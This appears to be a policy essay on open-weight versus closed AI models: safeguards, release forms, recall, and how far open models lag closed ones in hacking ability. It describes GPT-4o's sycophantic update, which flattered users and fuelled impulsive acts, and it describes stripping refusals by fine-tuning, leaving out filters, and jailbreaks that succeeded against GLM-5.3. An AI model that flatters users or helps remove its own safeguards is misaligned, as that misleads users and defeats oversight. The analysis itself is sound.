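# Open and closed AI models: why the boundary is blurring and what that does to security based on control

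## What weights are, and why keeping them is thought to bring safety

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer finds by training the model. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and change the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has put on the internet for anyone to download. A closed model's weights stay on the computers of the developer, or of hosting companies the developer has chosen, and everyone else uses the model as a service. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, run on closed models. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese; *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

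An open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Most developers who publish weights withhold both, so their models are not open source, though people often call them that.

Many plans for AI security assume that society is safer when developers keep a model's weights to themselves, because the developers can then monitor how people use the model, repair it and withdraw it. To see why this seems reasonable, and what it takes for granted, readers need to know what the file of weights contains and what a person can do with a copy.

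### How a model becomes a file

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. Text enters the network as numbers, and software turns the network's output numbers back into text. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the model's output with the output it should have given, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

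The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

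Much of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It needs far less computing power than pre-training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A clinic can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can improve how well a model handles their language. Fine-tuning can also make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

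According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two models, published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. OpenAI stored most of the numbers at little more than half a byte each, so the file is only 60.8 gibibytes. It fits on a cheap memory stick, and the model runs on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Training accounts for nearly all the expense, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

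### Using a model and having a copy

Outside software usually reaches a closed model through an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers. The model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a hosting company, and its weights stay there. Customers can word their requests however they like but have no direct access to the weights, and the operator can record what each account asked for. Apps such as ChatGPT work the same way but add a chat window.

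A person with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machine without relying on anyone else, and without an internet connection if they like. In an open letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) and other companies define such models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". For a business with confidential records, this is a large part of the appeal, since its data never pass through a third party's servers. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialised machines, so some people who can download a model can't run it on their own hardware. Most of them can rent a suitable machine from a cloud company.

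Privacy protects businesses that use a model, but it also hides criminals who do. Safeguards are measures that stop or discourage harmful use. Some are part of the weights and are copied with the file. Others are separate programs and procedures that the developer runs alongside the model.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a person with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from the training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Try to supply the knowledge through fine-tuning |
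| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | In the weights, as behaviour | Fine-tune the model until it complies |
| Standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt) | Around the model | Write different ones, or none |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | Leave them out |
| Monitoring of use | On the operator's servers | Nothing needed: the developer receives no record |
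| Identity checks and account bans | On the operator's servers | Nothing needed: there is no account |

A filter is typically a second, smaller program that reads the request before the model does, or the answer before the user does. Someone who runs the weights directly can simply leave the filter off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release alongside a model but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model itself. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it said that businesses wanting the protections built into its own products would in some cases have to rebuild them. It called the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would decide what system the model ended up in.

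Safeguards trained into a model cannot simply be switched off, because the habit of refusing is spread across the same billions of numbers as the ability to write a letter. Removing them takes data, computing power and some skill. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. They think the practical aim is to make tampering (changing the weights to strip out protections or add harmful abilities) as laborious as possible. Some safeguarding methods resist tampering much longer than others.

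Closed models can also be misused. Users of both open and closed models can try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. But someone using a model through an API can only change the wording of their requests, and the operator may have a record of each failed attempt. With a copy of the weights, they can try as many prompts as they like in private and then start changing the weights.

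### Two releases by the same company

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases, one open and one closed, to show how openness matters after something goes wrong.

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks several changes, each harmless on its own, combined to cause this. One was a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a score tends to favour agreeable answers, and it weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

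OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the fault. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Staff found the problem by monitoring the model in use. They watched internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them. Late that night they changed the system prompt, a quick repair that left the weights unchanged. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice of the rollback, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, none of whom had to install anything.

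OpenAI could have done none of this with gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that the model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If a serious fault were discovered, OpenAI could ask the site to remove the file, which would deter many casual users. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier, but one that a determined person can get past because others have stored copies and can post them again. OpenAI could also publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone adopt it. Sharma, a commentator quoted by GZERO Media in July 2026, pointed out that users can keep running an old version after the developer has found a dangerous flaw in it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use and, by its own terms, cannot be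 revoked for those who comply with it.

OpenAI knew this when it released gpt-oss-120b. The model card warns that attackers could fine-tune the published weights for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. For that reason, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model for dangerous uses itself to see how bad the result would be. GPT-4o had a bad update, whereas Casper and colleagues allege no defect in gpt-oss-120b that called for recall, which means withdrawing the model so that nobody can go on using it. They are comparing what the developer could do once a problem was found. The difference matters most for faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for and which became clear only once the public was using the update.

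### The argument from control to safety

From cases like these it is a short step to the view that keeping weights private makes society safer. The view is widespread in practice. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, presents the American approach as one of "developer-controlled safeguards". But people rarely spell out the steps. Written as an argument, it needs four premises:

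1. Every model is either held by its developer or public.
2. What a held model can do is not available elsewhere.
3. The holder can see misuse and stop it.
4. Being able to stop a model makes users and society resilient.

This argument is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for control of the weights to provide the security that plans expect from it. No writer discussed here has put it forward in this form, and some would reject parts of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to it in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He says that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them, and because nobody can withdraw weights after release. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, denies that Anthropic ever sought to ban open-weight models, and asks for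 mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The premises depend on one another. If a model could be partly private and partly public, "keep the weights" would no longer be a clear instruction. If the same ability were available elsewhere, a developer could shut down its own model without removing the ability from the world. A holder who could not see misuse would not know when to use its power to stop it. And even if a company had perfect control of its model, something further would have to connect that control to everyone else's safety.

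Models can be divided into held and public because weights are a file. That file is either only on machines the developer has chosen or also on strangers' machines, and a release cannot be reversed. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore faces two distinct outcomes. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

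Closed models cost so much that it is also easy to believe they can do things no other model can. Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Closed models filled the top eight places on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has measured the gap in the ability to attack computer systems. It found that the most capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 of June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. Sometimes only one company has a model with a particular ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Claude Mythos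 Preview, which their employer Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Until another model could do the same, anyone who controlled access to Mythos Preview also controlled who could use that ability.

A company that holds a model's weights is thought to be able to see misuse and stop it because every request passes through its machines. It can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns and enforce its rules. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking and biological weapons work, and it can close accounts. Some test evidence suggests that such safeguards matter. Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for getting round them, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese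 company Z.ai, and never against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic ran these tests, so it was comparing its own product with a competitor's.

Resilience, in the last premise, means the capacity to withstand a failure or an attack and recover from it. For users, the GPT-4o episode looks like a good example, because a fault reached them on a Friday and most of its effects were gone by Tuesday without any effort from them. For society, Mythos Preview is a better example. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders of computer systems through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers would have had the same tool at the same time as the defenders.

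## The forms of release between private and public

The argument's first premise is that every model is either held by its developer or public. Mythos Preview and gpt-oss-120b fit that description, but many recent models fit it poorly. Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, sells a private model it built from a public Chinese one. Meta moved away from publishing weights in April 2026 but had returned to it by October. Whether these cases count against the premise depends on what "open" and "closed" mean, and developers use both words loosely.

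### Open source, open weight and closed

"Open source" comes from software, where it describes programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition for software, published one for AI in 2024. To qualify, a developer must leave people free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also hand over what a person would need in order to do these things:

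- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the training data
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

Data information need not include training data that can't legally be shared, but the developer must still describe that data, state where it came from and explain how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list the public data it used and any data that others can get from third parties, with directions for obtaining both.

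Data causes so much trouble because a model has no obvious source code. Its weights come from training, not from a programmer writing them line by line. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares the openness of AI models, describes a disagreement over what a model's "source" is. Some people think it is the training code, while others think the training data is equally crucial.

An open-weight release only needs to include the weights. With the weights alone, people can't check what the developer trained the model on or rebuild it from scratch. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, though the developer may still publish a detailed account of how it made the model.

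The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses "open source" in the loose sense. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its paper on the model of that name, it writes that "we open-source our post-trained checkpoints", meaning the weights at the end of training. NVIDIA, which lists the model for its customers, reports about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text or images) of training data and gives the labelling method as "undisclosed". By the Open Source Initiative's standard, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model.

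Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard in August and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had little reason to make these releases look less open than they are. Fully open models exist, but they are rare among the models people use most. Mozilla mentions one from a Swiss public consortium, which released its weights, data and training code.

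Licences add to the confusion. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the initiative has approved, but says this doesn't make them open-source AI. A licence sets out what people may do with what they have received, but doesn't give them data the developer never published.

The mislabelling matters for security mainly when someone writes a rule that uses the term. If a law exempted "open source" models, a strict reading by a court would exempt almost none of the capable ones, while a loose reading would exempt nearly everything on Hugging Face. The label doesn't affect whether a released model can be recalled.

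### Five questions in place of one

Researchers gave up on a simple choice between open and closed some years ago. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model into six levels, based on releases between 2018 and 2022:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind, was a publicly known example.
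- **Staged.** The developer releases the model gradually. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying the risks as it went.
- **Hosted.** People use the model through a website or an app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- **API.** Outside software can send requests to the model, and some developers allow fine-tuning this way too.
- **Downloadable.** People can obtain the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
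- **Fully open.** The developer publishes everything, as the research group EleutherAI did with its language model GPT-J.

As a release moves towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study the model more easily, but the risks become harder to control. A single scale from closed to open is much better than two categories, but some of what Solaiman describes doesn't fit on it. Staged release is a schedule for widening access, and its last stage can be any of the later levels. Solaiman also treats gating, where a developer picks who gets access, as a separate choice that can apply to a download as well as to a service.

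Later work adds further distinctions. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) classifies models by completeness as well as openness, so that publishing a few parts under generous terms doesn't count as publishing all of them. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access. Even when a developer has made a model available to everyone, people need the resources to run it and the skill to use it, and the model has to be useful for what they want to do.

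Forms of release differ in at least five ways: who has the weights, what the terms allow, whether the developer has published the data and code, who can fine-tune the model, and what it takes to run it. Knowing one of these is often little help in predicting the others, as a handful of real models show.

| Model | Who has the weights | What the terms allow | Training data and code | Who can fine-tune it | What running it takes |
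|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as first offered | OpenAI | Use through the API | Withheld | OpenAI | Nothing: OpenAI runs it |
| Composer 2 | Cursor and its hosts | Use through Cursor's service | Withheld, but Cursor has described the training in detail | Cursor | Nothing: Cursor runs it |
| Kimi K2.5 | Anyone | Use and modification; very large products must credit the model | Mostly undisclosed | Anyone | Slightly more memory than Inkling |
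| Muse Spark Open | Anyone | Free use for many developers, with commercial limits | Not part of the release | Anyone | Two top-end Mac desktops |
| Inkling | Anyone | Use, modification and sale | Broad categories of data only | Anyone, on their own machines or a hosted service | Four to eight data-centre chips |
| GPT-J | Anyone | Use, modification and sale | Published | Anyone | One good graphics card |

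Cursor has kept the weights of Composer 2 private but has explained at length how it trained the model. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K2.5 but discloses little about its training data. A researcher who wants to understand how companies train coding models may therefore learn more from Composer 2, even though its weights are closed.

The last column varies widely even among downloadable models. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the full version needs at least two terabytes of chip memory, or eight Nvidia B300 chips, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 1.4 terabytes. Mozilla estimates that the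 best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

Many people cannot afford to run the strongest open-weight models themselves, but this gives the developer no control, and the cost is falling. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta describes running its 816-billion-parameter model on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

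People without the hardware to run an open-weight model usually use a hosting company. Seven such companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. Whoever ran the servers handling those requests could in principle have checked the requests for misuse. But the server operator need not be the developer, and a user who objects to being monitored can download the weights and run the model without the host.

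### Retraining a model without holding it

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model whose weights they never receive. A customer uploads examples of the answers they want. The operator trains a version of the model on these examples, keeps the result on its own servers, and lets the customer use it through the API.

Solaiman counts hosted fine-tuning as a form of API access, and regards such access as favourable for outside research because the operator can track what users do and users are unlikely to end up with a modified version of the model. The second reason is weaker for fine-tuning, because the customer is paying for a modified version, even though it stays on the operator's servers. Fine-tuning can also undo trained refusals, so an operator that offers it gives customers some of the power that otherwise comes only with a copy of the weights.

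When a customer fine-tunes a model through the operator's service, the operator can read the training examples before using them, test the altered model and delete it if the customer turns out to be a fraudster. The developer can still withdraw every version. None of this is possible when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model. Neither "open" nor "closed" describes this arrangement well, because the model file stays private but outsiders can change how the model behaves.

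Companies also sell fine-tuning for open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab offers it for Inkling through a platform called Tinker, and Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the company intended Inkling mainly as a base for fine-tuning. Tinker's operators can refuse a customer, as the operator of a closed model can, but that customer can download the weights from Hugging Face and fine-tune the model elsewhere.

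### Downloads with conditions

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though not all, use the model free of charge. A restriction on commercial use conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K2.5 are lighter. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), they are a modified version of the permissive MIT licence that requires products to credit the model once they pass 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

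Such conditions affect companies with lawyers but hardly affect criminals, who are already breaking laws with heavier penalties than a licence carries. They also don't keep the file in one place. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models, has posted a converted copy of Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face. The copy carries Meta's licence label, and the page has instructions for running the model with a few typed commands. Whether such terms still bind anyone after several rounds of copying is a question for the law on released models.

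In a gated release, the developer tries to limit who has copies of the model, for example by sending weights only to researchers who apply and agree not to pass them on. Solaiman considers this unreliable as a technical barrier, since researchers share things within their own circles and the developer can't see someone sending a file to a colleague. Gating does still deter some people. A gated download is the closest to a midpoint between private and public release, but the weights tend to spread beyond the people approved to have them.

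### Private products from public weights

Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, in March 2026. Users soon noticed references to Kimi in it and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor built the model. The team compared several possible base models on tests that included predicting Cursor's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5. It continued the general training on a large body of data, mostly code. Then it had the model attempt many programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's working environment and adjusted the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, told users that only about a quarter of the computing power used to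 make the final model had gone into the base model.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Composer 2.5, which followed in May, used the same base model. In June, NextBigFuture's *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026) reported that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, so its dependence on Kimi may have been temporary.

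Composer 2 is closed because Cursor can monitor its use, correct it and withdraw it. But Cursor controls only its own work. If Cursor withdrew Composer 2, customers would lose what the additional training had taught the model, while Kimi K2.5, the model it started from, would remain available to everyone. Composer 2 can also inherit faults from Kimi K2.5. Suppose researchers found a dangerous behaviour that Kimi K2.5 had learned in its original training and further training hadn't removed. Cursor could repair its own version, but Moonshot couldn't repair that version or the copies on other people's machines. A buyer told only that Composer 2 was closed wouldn't know that it might share a weakness with a public model. At first, Cursor's customers had to work out the connection for themselves.

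Inkling is less closely tied to Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, trained it from scratch, so it contains none of Kimi K2.5's weights. But the company used answers generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. According to Raschka, who writes about how language models work, the company pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on the answers of these "teacher" models. It then used most of its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and learned from the results.

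This was distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The company did it openly with models whose weights were already public, which differs from distilling a closed model against its owner's wishes. It is hard to say how much of Inkling's ability came from the models it was distilled from. In the company's own tests, it was level with Kimi K2.5 on a set of software repairs (77.6% against 76.8%) but well ahead on command-line work (63.8% against 51.3%) and on a safety test with adversarial prompts (78% against 54.1%). A plain copy wouldn't show that pattern, but it is unsurprising given the large amount of training that followed the distillation.

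Outsiders can't easily trace which models were used to develop Inkling. Its model card lists public sources, third parties and synthetic data as the origins of its training data, but doesn't name the models that generated the synthetic data. Even if Moonshot could recall Kimi K2.5, Inkling would keep working as before.

### Models that change sides

For years Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights, through its Llama models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised at the time that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

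By August Meta had returned to open releases. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the company had published Muse Glimmer and would open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model. A security plan that classified Muse Spark 1.2 as closed in September was out of date a month later.

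Moonshot planned to move Kimi K3.1 Pro from closed to open within two weeks. It put the model into its apps and API on 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot's announcement calls the model open-weight, but at launch nobody outside the company could download it, so in practice it was still closed. Enough models are in this position that Mozilla's ranking has a separate category for weights that a developer has promised but not released.

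The model a developer publishes may also differ from the one it sells. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. One product name can therefore cover a closed model and an open one that behave differently, so test results for the closed model may not apply to the open one.

### Whether outside copies exist

A defender of the first premise can accept all of this and still reply that licences, data, cost and fine-tuning services matter to researchers and businesses, but someone who needs to stop a dangerous model only needs to know whether copies exist outside the developer's reach. The developer can switch the model off only if there are none. The awkward cases are easy to classify on this test. Composer 2 and any fine-tuned model on an operator's servers are held, and Kimi K2.5, Inkling and Muse Spark Open are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was held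 at launch and would become public once its weights were released.

A developer that places weights with a hosting company, or with researchers who have signed an agreement, can recall them only if the recipients delete the file when asked and have not already shared it. The developer has no way to check. In 2022, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion planned to offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman records. It is safest to treat gated weights as public when planning for an emergency, even if most recipients are honest. A trusted host with good security is less risky, but its machines are still one more place from which the weights can leak.

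A model can also move from closed to open, but not back. Meta could turn a closed model into an open one in October, but its turn away from open weights in April applied only to new models and did not affect the Llama files already on other people's machines. "Held" describes only a model's current status, which a business decision or a theft can change at any time.

The premise therefore holds, but in a much narrower form than the argument from control to safety needs. If no outside copies of a model's weights exist, the developer can withdraw those weights. But the developer may still not be the only one who decides how the model behaves, because hosted fine-tuning gives customers a say. Where outside copies do exist, their use can still be monitored, since much of the use of open-weight models passes through hosting companies. The test also applies to only one set of weights at a time,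 while abilities pass between models through shared foundations and training data. For example, even if Cursor deleted every copy of Composer 2, a rival could start again from Kimi K2.5.

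## How long a closed model's lead lasts

A rival can train a model from scratch that does the same things as Composer 2 or Kimi K2.5, and a developer can't prevent that by guarding its weights. The argument's second premise, that what a held model can do is not available elsewhere, is therefore true only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months. They vary because researchers test different abilities and count from different days.

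### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the developer published the open model's weights. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

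When Raschka did the calculation on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level. The 64-day and 93-day figures are both right. The first is how long open-weight developers took to catch up, and the second is how old the best downloadable ability was on 3 December. The time to catch up would be 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began offering the model through its API.

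Other releases were further behind when their weights came out: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, by 175. The gaps follow no clear trend.

This method works only for levels that an open-weight model has already reached. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score. If leads are growing, the figures will reflect it only after open-weight models reach the newer levels.

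### How the choice of test changes the answer

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, against several closed models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. The difference is within the margin of error, so GLM-5.2 did not lag behind Opus 4.8 on this test. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

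GPQA can hide a gap in two ways. The leading models all score above 90%, so a better model can't score much higher. The questions are also public, so models may have been trained on them. Comparing GPQA with PortBench can't separate these effects, because PortBench is both harder and secret.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that no single set of tests can measure the lag over several years, because models improve on each test until it no longer distinguishes between them. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each. In its account, a leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. With each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

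Researchers can also combine many tests into an index. CAISI does this with item response theory, a statistical method that uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. An index is less sensitive to one odd test, but its result still depends on which tests it includes.

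### Estimates for hacking and for general ability

The most detailed public study of hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older.

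AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The published range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

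AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had since narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

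AISI partly answered this in a later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published its own estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

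Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or eight points on its index, behind closed models in general ability. Individual scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than that gap.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
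| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models as a group | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
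| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Much of the difference between Epoch's and AISI's estimates for hacking comes from the dates they used. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was no longer new. Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Measured from the end of August, when that hold ended, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind, similar to what AISI found for GLM-5.2.

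Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. According to The Decoder, this may be because developers who train on closed models' answers get few about hacking, since the closed models' filters block them. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind in general ability than in hacking, so it isn't clear that the difference is consistent.

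### Will open-weight models overtake closed ones?

Mozilla measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses data from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's simplified fit to these data, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are 4.4 months behind. That lag is 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one should manage tasks of about seven hours.

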